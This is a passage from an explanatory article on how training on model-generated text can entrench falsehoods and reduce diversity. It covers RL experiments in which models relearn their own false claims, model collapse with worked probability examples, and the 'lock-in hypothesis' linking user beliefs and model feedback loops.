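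They trained six open models in this way on 3,609 questions and collected false claims from reasoning that had led to correct answers. They turned each claim into a multiple-choice question and measured how often the model picked the false option before and after the training step that rewarded it. That rate rose by an average of 4.83 percentage points, compared with 0.17 points for unrewarded false claims that the models made about other questions.

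It made almost no difference whether the model had taken the claim back in its reasoning. The models also became less likely to decline questions about their own false claims. This is direct evidence that models can learn back what they invented, though the effect on each claim is small. Picking a falsehood from four options is easier than producing it unprompted, but the probability of producing it also rose. Another language model classified the claims as true or false, and it will have made some mistakes.

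### What model collapse explains

The best-known worry about training on generated text is model collapse, which is a different problem from models relearning falsehoods. In 2024 Ilia Shumailov and colleagues reported that models trained indiscriminately on other models' output develop "irreversible defects", in which rare events vanish and the output becomes narrower. *Context Collapse* (2026) describes this work and the debate that followed.

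A simple example shows why rare content goes first. Suppose one document in 1,000 mentions a certain village. A model learns this frequency exactly and writes 1,000 new documents, which become the only training text for the next model. The chance that none of them mentions the village is

$$\left(1-\tfrac{1}{1000}\right)^{1000} \approx 37\%$$

If that happens, no later model can learn about the village. A subject that fills half the documents does not face this risk.

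An invented title that appears once can vanish in the same way, so model collapse doesn't favour falsehoods over truths. It could still lead to more hallucinations, because a model that has lost the facts about the village may invent some. But these inventions would vary, so no particular falsehood would become fixed. *SynthSentry* notes that models in such experiments remain fluent while becoming less accurate, so readers might not notice the errors.

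The early experiments now look less like ordinary development. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) reports that collapse typically appears within a few generations if developers add too little fresh human data. The formula for how a model's phrasing spreads through a field also applies here, with fresh human text taking the place of the model. Suppose fresh human text makes up 10% of the documents in each round. Ignoring chance, after ten rounds a fact that had disappeared would return to about 65% of its normal frequency, and a falsehood that never occurs in human text would fall to about 35% of its starting frequency. But if people have copied the falsehood into their own articles, fresh human text will keep supplying it.

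Researchers still disagree about how well mixing real and generated data works. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites one result that a substantial share of real data limits the damage and another that collapse persists even in mixed data. *Context Collapse* reports that as little as 0.1% generated data can stop a model from improving as its training set grows. That would be a serious problem for developers, but it wouldn't necessarily mean that the model gets worse. Critics also argue that many of the catastrophic scenarios depend on unrealistic training setups.

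### When people and the model learn from each other

The loop could also run through people's beliefs. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that models learn beliefs from people, repeat them with added authority, and then learn the strengthened beliefs back. They call it lock-in when a belief becomes so dominant that opposing evidence can hardly shift it.

In one mathematical model, a group of people estimate a quantity such as the depth of a lake. Each person takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement every day and reports an overall estimate to an AI system, which combines the reports and announces the result. Everyone then adjusts their own estimate. People mistakenly treat the announcement as independent evidence, although it partly consists of what they reported the day before. They therefore count their own measurements twice, report the result with more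 confidence, and then count them again.

Whether this echo grows or fades depends on trust. Let $\lambda_1$ be the weight that the system gives each person's stated confidence and $\lambda_2$ the weight that each person gives the system's, where 1 means taking it at face value. With $N-1$ people and one AI system, the group locks in if

$$(N-1)\,\lambda_1\lambda_2 > 1$$

With 100 people and both weights at 0.05, the product is 0.25, so the echo fades and the estimates approach the true depth. With both weights at 0.2, the product is 4, and the echo grows much faster than new measurements accumulate. The group becomes ever more certain of an estimate that depends mostly on the first few days.

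Qiu and colleagues describe this as converging on a false belief, but the theorem only establishes that the estimate won't settle on exactly the right value. A group that became certain the lake was 20.1 metres deep when it was 20 would count as holding a false belief. With 100 people measuring independently, the early average would usually be fairly close. The certainty is more worrying, because later measurements couldn't correct an error that the early ones happened to share. The result also assumes that nobody learns to discount the echo, and Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that fact-checking and sources of knowledge independent of users work against lock-in.

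They then simulated the process with language models. A hundred copies of a small model played people with opinions taken from an online debating forum, and another copy played an authority that summarised everyone's views and reported them back. On all four topics, the group converged near one end of the range of opinion. The topics were matters of judgement, such as whether population decline is good for young people, so the simulation didn't test whether a group would converge on a clear factual error. Language models may also defer to an authority more easily than people do, particularly when their instructions tell them how much to trust it.

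Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a collection of conversations that 167,062 people had with ChatGPT models over about a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, mainly on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over time among GPT-4 users but rose among GPT-3.5 users. On their main measure, the trend also turned downwards at each of the three dates when a new model version replaced an old one. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures showed a decline after updates, but only two of the declines were statistically significant.

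A fall in variety after an update could mean that the new version had absorbed users' opinions and was feeding them back, or that people used it for different tasks. Qiu and colleagues write that they don't know why the drops occurred. They didn't measure what users believed or whether those beliefs were true, and they didn't trace any particular claim from users into a model and back.
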